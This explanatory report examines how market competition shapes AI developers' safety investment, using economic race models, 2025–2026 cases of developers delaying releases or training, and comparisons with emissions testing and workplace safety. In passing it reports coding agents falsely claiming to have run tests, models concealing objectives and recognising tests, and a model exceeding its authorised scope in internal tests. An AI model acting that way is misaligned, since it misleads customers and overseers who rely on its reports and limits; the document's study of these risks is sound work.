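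Safety can raise or lower sales. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results. But some customers want what a careful developer refuses to provide. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that the company warned that the resulting dispute with the government could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

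### Safety along the supply chain

Frontier developers sell much of their output to businesses that build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain as a game between one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that use it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the provider, bear the fines or lost reputation from such accidents.

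The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the penalty for accidents, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as data grows. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data does.

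If the provider has not already done enough, each firm adds training until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of data and A is how much the firm's profit rises when its unit cost falls. Competition works through A. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and sells more holidays, and it takes some of those sales from other agencies. The agency counts them as a gain, but for the industry they are partly a transfer from one member to another. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than the firms would if they were maximising their joint profit.

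Under these formulas, with m firms and with γ running from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, A is (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times the value that maximises industry profit. For five firms with γ at one half, this factor is 2.33. If β is also 1, each firm's total safety training is about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit.

That may still be too little for everyone else. If consumers' gains from the products count as well as profits, the same five firms fall about 3% short of the best level. This benchmark leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the real shortfall is probably larger. Adding competitors can also reduce each firm's safety training, because a firm that sells less earns less from lowering its costs.

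By contrast, the provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, so the return grows with the number of firms. But the provider trains the model before it bargains over fees, and then captures only part of the value. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, the firms add their own training, and ρ is one half. The provider then does about a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit. The firms would all gain by paying it to do more, but each bargains separately and nobody collects contributions from them all.

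Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little in safety, because competition also makes the firms value safety more than the industry as a whole does, which raises the provider's investment. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results.

Frontier developers are the providers in this model, so the less encouraging result applies to them. The model also has only one provider, assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and excludes catastrophic risks. It is a good guide to risks such as chatbots producing embarrassing output, but a poor guide to the risk of AI agents attacking other companies.

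### Whether competition improves alignment

Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about the developers themselves. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, he argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend.

His main example is Petri, an AI agent that tests another model through realistic conversations in which it tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A separate AI model then scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said Petri gave researchers "an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025, with significant progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI.

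Rinehart writes about pressure to release. Customers' demand for usable models probably connects that pressure to alignment. A coding agent that falsely reports having run its tests is less useful to customers, so a developer that fixes the problem can sell more. The customer is also the person harmed, so no externality weakens the developer's incentive. Tsoy's travel agencies would pay for a better-behaved chatbot for the same reason.

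This covers faults that paying customers notice and dislike, such as sabotage, carelessness with their files and lies about finished work. It covers flattery less well, since many users enjoy it. It covers misuse even less well, because the customer wants the harmful result and a refusal loses the sale. Customers also can't see how well a developer guards its models against theft or what its agents do in internal tests, and they can't learn from experience about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

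Better scores may also overstate the improvement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Rinehart himself says the trend is not guaranteed to survive the next large jump in capability.

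### Cases of restraint

If delay is as expensive as the private test implies, developers that hold models back should lose business. Several held something back in 2025 and 2026, but most of the evidence about the cost comes from the companies themselves.

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that rivals were rushing out their own models and that Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei described the decision as painful.

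The business shows no sign of damage. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of March to $3 billion at the end of May, largely because its models were good at writing code. But the delay was too short to be much of a test. Other developers were also taking precautions that year, and a precaution puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when its rivals take it too. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

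Amodei disclosed in October 2026 that Anthropic had trained a model in its powerful Mythos class by February but did not release it to the public until June. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) explains that the model's safeguards against hacking weren't ready, so Anthropic gave access only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their cyber defences. The blog Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

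Amodei made that estimate himself, in his own defense. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence, and Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list also included turning away companies under Chinese control.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, and it withheld Mythos for most of that time. Growth slowed in the third quarter, after the release. Anthropic's other products were selling well in the spring, and nobody can observe what it would have earned by releasing Mythos in February, so these figures don't show that withholding a model increases sales.

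Mythos is still the best of these cases for the view that a developer will sometimes accept a cost it won't recover in the market. Much of the benefit went to companies that gained time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities, whether or not they were Anthropic's customers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them, some in ways the public couldn't see. Calvin's own list included $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, so a company can give up part of one lead while working hard to build the next.

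In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed. OpenAI gave up the launch while its main competitor had a strong new product. Writing about Anthropic's prospectus in late October, thezvi judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2.

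OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face could have been very expensive. The decision may therefore have passed the private test. If so, it shows that some safety pays, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when safety doesn't pay.

### Anthropic's prospectus and the pretraining delay

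Anthropic first made its next delay public in a warning to investors. The company had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June. The public version has more than 90 pages of risk factors, where a company must say what could hurt shareholders. Anthropic disclosed there that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. It wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

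Yeni Şafak quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that being careful "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't have similar limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

These statements deserve more weight than claims in a blog post because a company can face legal action over a misleading prospectus. But lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic warned that both too much safety and too little could hurt its business, without estimating the size of either effect. Thezvi also thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would give up for safety, which would make sense in a document meant to sell shares.

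Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI says that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Amodei promised a longer delay if progress was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company was moving dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards.

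A six-week delay may set Anthropic back more than it once did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. But Anthropic keeps some of the benefit of protecting its weights, because a thief who copied them would have the company's most valuable product. Protecting them is therefore much closer to an ordinary business expense than withholding Mythos was.

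Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45, which added about $190 billion to its market value. Investors may have been rewarding restraint, but MSCI, whose indexes many investment funds copy, also added the shares to its global index at the close of trading that day. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) notes that this forced index funds to buy, and that outsiders can't tell which factor decided the price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists two more influences: reports of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption, and speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations.

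The shares were also volatile, having climbed 24% from their low on 25 November to the last close before the announcement. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by more than a month, so only the details and Amodei's wider commitments were new to them.

Tech Trenches acknowledges that index buying makes the market reaction harder to interpret, but still concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. That conclusion is too strong. If the delay had cost Anthropic six full weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate, the loss would have been about $7.8 billion, or 0.6% of its market value before the announcement, which is too small to detect within a 16% rise.

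Tech Trenches' stronger objection is that outsiders can't verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The blog does believe that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

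This weakens the case that the market can reward delay. If customers, recruits and investors can't tell a real delay from one that is only announced, a developer can get the reward without waiting, and a competitor that waits gains nothing extra. Outside inspection could help. METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October, so inspectors with similar access could presumably check a training schedule. But the public would still depend on what the company let the inspectors publish, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

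## Testing whether being first pays more than being safe

How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends on the first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit a developer gains by deploying first.

Suppose two developers have models ready to release, and the customers for them are worth 100. If both wait until they finish testing, they split the customers and earn 50 each. If only one deploys now, it takes 80 and leaves its rival 20. Deploying now also costs the deployer 20 in expected accident losses. A developer's earnings are then:

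| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 50 | 20 |
| Developer deploys now | 60 | 30 |

Deploying now earns a developer 10 more than waiting, whatever its rival does, so both deploy and earn 30 each. They would have earned 50 each if both had waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the first mover's share falls to 65, both developers wait. Deploying alone earns 45, less than the 50 each earns if both wait. If one has already deployed, the other earns 35 by waiting and 30 by deploying too.

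Racing pays only if the first mover's share is above 70. Above that point, its gain over an even split is larger than the accident losses it expects to bear itself. The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, however large.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) is an early formal model of such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites it for the argument that a first-mover advantage can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even when it makes harm more likely. Later models add factors missing from the two-firm example, such as the length of the race and what rivals can learn from each other's releases.

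### Where a first-mover advantage could come from

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe several sources of first-mover advantage. A developer with more users collects more of the prompts and corrections that improve a model. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers find it harder to leave once an AI agent has learned their habits and become part of their work. As frontier models become more expensive, a market of a given size has room for fewer developers, and latecomers may be shut out.

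Each of these could be weak in practice. Choi and colleagues cite research by Hagiu and Wright arguing that user data gives less of an advantage when rivals can get the same data, or when extra data soon stops improving the product. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers also know more about what customers want and what regulators will require. They say they analyze the more pessimistic case, in which being first matters.

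### A race in which developers copy whoever earns more

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more. No developer goes bankrupt, so the simulation models adaptation.

Two developers need W rounds of work to win a final prize, B. Each round also brings in a smaller revenue, b. A safe developer pays a cost, c, in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. But a disaster may wipe out its earnings. The chance of this is p if it skips safety in every round, and proportionally less if it skips safety in only some. Monitors may also catch it, and then it earns nothing for that round.

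Developers can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds, for example, the prize is worth 100 a round, while revenue in the simulations was only 4 a round. Ignoring revenue and safety costs, average earnings per round are:

- B/2W each for two safe developers, who tie.
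- (1 − p)sB/2W each for two unsafe developers, who also tie but finish sooner.
- (1 − p)sB/W for an unsafe developer that races a safe one, which gets nothing.

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when

p > 1 − 1/s

But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if it earns more on average when half the population is safe and half is unsafe. The unsafe developer's earnings against the two kinds of rival add up to 3(1 − p)sB/2W, and the safe developer's to B/2W, so safe behaviour spreads when

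p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is above 78%, developers become safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would all earn more if they were all safe. Below 33%, unsafe behaviour spreads and earns developers more than safe behaviour would.

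The thresholds differ because the winner takes the whole prize. A developer that is only 1% faster than its rival still wins all of it, so the upper threshold never falls below two thirds, however little time the developer saves by skipping safety. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) divides the revenue earned before the race ends in proportion to speed, but it has the same thresholds because the final prize still decides the outcome.

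The lower threshold needs even more caution. Earnings are averaged per round, so finishing a third sooner counts as earning 50% more. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains this averaging in a version of the model that adds private regulators. Han and colleagues also measure social welfare by what the developers earn. They find that the results hold when competitors share the damage from a disaster, but the calculation leaves out people outside the race. A 30% chance of disaster could therefore count as acceptable, even though the public would bear much of the harm.

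Long races favor safe developers more than short ones do. If the same prize takes a million rounds to reach, it is worth only 0.01 a round, and a developer has more to lose from a disaster that wipes out its regular revenue. In simulations with a 60% risk of disaster, unsafe developers took over the short race, while safe developers and those that copied their rivals took over the long one. Developers in a long race can be safer than is good for their earnings, though this depends on the cost of safety. In the simulations, safety cost 1 a round, half of what each of two competing safe developers took in.

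The most important factor is whether developers expect a decisive end to the race soon. Askell and colleagues think AI could instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that case, developers would still hurry when the gap between them is small, but a leader with a large lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

### Choosing when to release a model

Choi and colleagues study the decision in the opening example, whether to release a model now or test it first, but they let the two firms learn from tests and from each other. Their model has two periods and works like this:

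1. Each firm's AI model is unsafe with probability λ. Correlated risk, the tendency of rival systems to be safe or unsafe together because they are built alike, runs from ρ = 0 (unrelated) to ρ = 1 (identical).
2. Each firm either deploys in the first period or tests its model and decides in the second. The test catches an unsafe model with probability β and never flags a safe one.
3. A safe model earns a profit of 1 per period if it has the market to itself, or half that if two firms share the market from the start. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe that costs a lone firm L and society D, which is usually larger.
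4. Deployment shows for certain whether a model is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe model before the second period.
5. A firm that deployed a safe model first keeps a share k of the market, more than half, if its rival arrives in the second period.

The second period counts δ times as much as the first. The researchers compare the two firms' choices under competition with the choices that would maximize their joint profit. They call it a race to the bottom when both firms deploy early even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did.

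If tests are perfect, nobody has to deploy a model to find out whether it is safe. The expected first-period profit of a firm that deploys early and alone is

E = (1 − λ) − λL

The researchers assume that this is negative, so the only reason to deploy early is the head start, which is worth

P = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

If P is larger than the expected loss, each firm deploys early whatever the other does. If P is less than half the expected loss, both wait. In between, each firm does what it expects its rival to do. The lower threshold is half the loss because two firms that deploy together split the market and therefore the loss.

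For example, let λ be 55% and let L and δ both be 1. The expected loss from deploying early and alone is 0.10. The value of the head start is then:

| First mover keeps | Unrelated faults (ρ = 0) | Identical faults (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.061: depends on expectations | 0.135: both deploy early |
| 65% | 0.030: both wait | 0.068: depends on expectations |

Correlated risk makes racing more likely because a head start is valuable only against a rival that also has a safe model. If the rival's model fails its test, the rival stays out and the other firm gets the whole market even without a head start. When the models are built alike, a firm with a safe model more often faces a rival that has one too. If the faults are identical and the first mover keeps 80%, both firms deploy early and earn 0.175 each, though each would earn 0.225 if both waited.

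The researchers call the cases that depend on expectations a race driven by fear of missing out. Both firms would rather wait, but each deploys because it thinks the other will. In the top left cell of the table, a firm does better by waiting unless it thinks its rival is more than about 79% likely to deploy early.

This matters for anyone who hopes developers will agree to slow down. Askell and colleagues list high trust as one of five factors that help AI companies cooperate, along with large gains from cooperating and small gains from cheating. Trust alone could be enough in a race driven by fear of missing out, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that is sure its rival will wait still earns more by deploying.

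### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

When safety tests are imperfect and firms' models are similar, a firm can gain by waiting, because the success or failure of a rival's release shows whether its own model is safe. Fewer firms can then deploy early than would maximise their joint profit, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

Suppose the faults are identical, each model is 62% likely to be unsafe, tests catch three quarters of unsafe models, and the first mover keeps 65% of the market (with L and δ still at 1). A firm then earns:

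| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.054 | 0.133 |
| Firm deploys early | 0.007 | 0.070 |

Both firms would earn more if both deployed early, but each does better by letting the other go first, so neither deploys.

A firm has reason to wait and learn from a rival's release only if the rival's record is more informative than the firm's own test. If the test is more informative, the firm will rely on it even when the rival's model has failed, so it gains nothing from watching, and the rival's early release only increases the pressure to deploy. Firms can also wait when their models have unrelated faults, in the hope that the rival will fail and leave them the market.

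The researchers sort the possibilities into three regimes, again with L and δ at 1. If the first mover keeps 80%, races to the bottom can occur when the chance that a model is unsafe is between 50% and about 62%. Between about 62% and 73%, firms can wait longer than is best for their joint profit. Above about 73%, nobody deploys early and joint profit is maximized. A smaller first-mover advantage lowers the 62% boundary, to about 57% if the first mover keeps 65%. When the chance that a model is unsafe is above two thirds, the size of the advantage no longer affects which regime applies.

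These boundaries are based on the assumption that when firms' expectations could lead to either of two outcomes, the firms choose the one that is better for both. Races driven by fear of missing out can occur in many more cases, including some inside the middle regime.

Better testing doesn't always end a race. Consider a case where the firms' models have identical faults, a model has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the first mover keeps 65%. If tests catch three quarters of unsafe models, both firms deploy early, which also maximises their joint profit because they learn much more from deployment than from testing. If tests are perfect, their joint profit is highest when both wait. But a firm still loses by waiting if its rival deploys early, so both may keep deploying early.

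The most restrictive assumption is that early deployment loses money on average. With L at 1, this requires a model to be more likely unsafe than safe. If a model has a 1% chance of being unsafe, an accident must cost the firm more than 99 times one period's profit. If a period is three months, that would be roughly $185 billion for Anthropic, which made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the expected cost is lower, both firms deploy immediately. Two firms that had agreed to maximise their joint profit would do the same, so ending the competition between them would not delay the release. The danger would come from harm to other people.

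Waiting too long is a failure only from the firms' point of view. When the possible damage to society is large and the two periods count about equally, the researchers find that society does best if no firm deploys early. In that case, firms that hold back in the hope of learning from each other are doing what the public would want.

Both results depend on the developer being able to withdraw an unsafe model, which the developer of an open model can't do. Early deployment is much less useful as an experiment for that developer, because it would learn that its model was unsafe but couldn't stop the harm.

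### More competitors and a catastrophe that hits everyone

Most of the models so far have two developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of developers affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe.

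They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous, because each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also increases the danger depends on how many firms there are.

Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

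Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 60, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. Winning is then worth 30 − 42 = −12 on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody raced. But a firm still does better by trying to win if another firm will build AGI anyway, because dropping out would then lose it 42 on average.

This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it, and why they might sincerely want rules that slow everyone down. The explanation depends on a firm believing that its withdrawal would barely change the risk. That is easier to believe with ten competitors than with two or three, and AI has few frontier developers.

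Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals should then slow down too. In the opening example, a rival's restraint doesn't change a firm's choice, since deploying now earns 10 more either way. In their model, firms choose how much to spend on speed, and a slower rival presumably makes extra speed less valuable. But the commitment has to be credible, and rivals have little reason to slow down for a developer that has dropped its pause pledge and whose delays nobody can verify.

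### How people behaved in an experimental race

These models show what developers would do if they calculated correctly or copied those who earned more. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis.

Each participant played a company racing one other company. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, knowing each other's past choices and progress. Safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. When the race ended, the company in front won 100, or the two split it if they were level.

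A company that won or tied could still lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour, and it didn't. The 10% group, which they added later, did play unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A figure caption in the paper gives this difference the other way round, but the regressions and the discussion agree that people were safer when the risk was higher.)

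Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals' choices. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The ratio was only about 1.3, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the kind of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others.

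The evidence for the paper's title claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among people who had just played unsafe, by contrast, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to do so again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risks than that they fear falling behind.

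The prize may also explain why people took risks at every level. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe round turns a tie worth 50 into a win worth 100. Even in the 90% group, it adds only a 10% chance of losing everything, so expected earnings rise from 59 to about 99.

As the researchers acknowledge, everyone had a rival and played for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play resulted from competition. A group playing for a smaller prize would have directly tested the effect of a first-mover advantage. The participants were also not executives, and their choices couldn't hurt anyone outside the game.

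The researchers then ran an imitation model of the same game. When imitation was strong and the maximum risk was 10%, always playing unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to play unsafe first and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to play safe first and then copy. A large enough private loss can therefore change which behaviour succeeds, as in the opening example. But the model fitted the participants best when imitation was weak and behaviour was noisy, so they followed these strategies only loosely.

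*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a similar race. The models differed in how they responded to risk, opponents and being ahead or behind. The researchers describe these findings as exploratory.

### Telling which kind of race AI developers are in

An observer could distinguish the possibilities by watching when developers test and release their models:

| Situation | What an observer would expect to see |
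|---|---|
| Early release is profitable in itself | Developers release quickly even when no rival is close |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Developers cut testing even when they have good reason to think rivals will wait |
| Fear of missing out | Developers cut testing when a rival is about to launch, and restore it when rivals give believable assurances |
| Waiting for a rival to experiment | Finished models stay unreleased until a similar one has been in use for a while without trouble |

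Anthropic and OpenAI both say their restraint depends partly on what rivals do, which fits fear of missing out. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, since it would also gain if everybody slowed down. We could tell the two apart by watching what developers do once they are confident that their rivals will wait, though so far nobody has given them that confidence.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos for about four months counts against the first row of the table, at least for that model. It also fits the idea that a developer well ahead of its rivals can be more cautious. No clear case has appeared of a developer waiting for a rival. In the examples of restraint from 2025 and 2026, developers attributed their restraint to problems with their own models, safeguards or security.

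Customers' behaviour suggests that releasing a model publicly before competitors gives a developer little lasting advantage. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic released Claude, yet Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue in 2026 and now earns most of its money from recent models. Customers who move to new models that quickly don't stay loyal to whichever developer came first, but they do make each week a model is on the market valuable to its developer. This competition is closer to the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues describe than to a race with a final prize.

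Using a new model to build the next one could give a much more lasting lead. A developer can do this without releasing the model, so one that withholds a model from the public may lose sales but keep its research lead. Delaying pretraining, or waiting before using a new model for AI research, gives up more of that lead. Outsiders can see public releases but not how developers use their models internally, so they may be measuring the less important kind of lead.

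Correlated risk is easier to check, because researchers could test whether an attack or fault found in one developer's model also affects its rivals' models. There are already hints that it often would, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both had trouble with misbehaving agents, and several developers began to worry about biological weapons at around the same time.

The effect of shared faults on the pace of releases is harder to predict, because they make a head start more valuable but also make a rival's release more informative. If AI models keep getting better at recognising when they are being tested, developers will learn less from testing and have more reason to let someone else release first. That caution helps the public only if the first developer to release can withdraw its model before the model does serious harm.

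## Comparing with industries that have longer records

The AI industry is too young to show how competition affects safety in the long run, but researchers have studied the question in industries with thousands of firms or decades of records. Their results are mixed, largely because the industries differ in who notices a hazard and who bears the consequences.

### When customers want a lenient inspector

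New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to run them. Drivers want to pass, while the harm from a false pass falls on everyone who breathes the exhaust. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) asked in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* whether garages with more competitors nearby pass more cars. They used 28 million tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by being lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage lost their repair work too.

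On average, 93% of cars passed. The researchers controlled for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year. They found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, or about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first competitor probably had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising up to at least the fifth. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had a competitor that close.

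They inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. They acknowledge that the result does not prove causation, because garages choose where to open and busy areas may differ in ways the data don't capture. But several comparisons make cheating the most likely explanation. For example, facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

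Another comparison uses a change in the testing rules. A car's computer stores codes for faults in its emissions system. A mechanic can erase them just before a test, but this also resets several self-checks, which take substantial driving to complete. The rules let models from 1996 to 2000 take the test with two self-checks incomplete, and later models with only one, so erasing the codes to pass is harder with later models. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones. Competition apparently weakened the test only where mechanics could easily manipulate it.

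New garages responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established garages did. They needed customers more, since about three quarters of them closed within two years. The threat of punishment didn't stop the practice either. In 2010 the state audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Other researchers have found that competition makes companies behave better. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved also did worse in the market afterwards, but the effect was significant only when they had strong competitors.

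The two findings are compatible because competition gives customers more power, whether they object to misconduct or want it. Customers who object can punish a company only if they can go elsewhere, and those who want the misconduct can use the same freedom to reward it, as New York's drivers did.

### Whether safer firms survive longer

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) studied selection more directly by following more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014. They compared organisations whose workers had filed claims for disabling injuries with those with no claims. A disabling injury was one that caused at least three days off work or was expected to cause permanent disability. An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under new owners.

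Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, a summary from the Fisher College of Business at a co-author's university. Most of the research team had expected safe workplaces to survive longer because they would attract and keep better staff.

The pattern depended on size. Among organisations with more than 100 employees, those with claims were more likely to survive than those without, unless the claims cost over $9 million a quarter, which almost never happened. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. High claims costs were also more likely to hurt young or fast-growing organisations. Rosbach writes in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that a company can find it cheaper to pay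 small fines than to prevent injuries.

The best objection is that injuries may be a sign of something else that helps a firm survive. A factory with a full order book runs more shifts, so it has more injuries and is also less likely to close. The researchers controlled for growth, output per worker, staff turnover and industry, but had only indirect measures of some of these. Their data also couldn't show why organisations with claims lasted longer.

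Random inspections provide a better test of how being made safer affects a firm. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* reviews a 2012 study by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, who compared 409 Californian firms that safety officials had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar firms. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% on average and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no change in sales, employment or survival. The Department rates the causal evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't know which firms were in the original draw and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

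This makes it less likely that modest safety improvements put firms out of business, but it doesn't refute the Oregon result. A 9.5% fall in injuries is much smaller than the difference between having claims and having none. If the effect on survival were proportional to the fall in injuries, even the largest Oregon difference would shrink to about 5%, which would be easy to miss in a comparison of 818 firms.

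### When an accident stops the owner's income

After states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold power in a market. In an early version of her study, Hausman (2011) recounted that some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety, while others thought they would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

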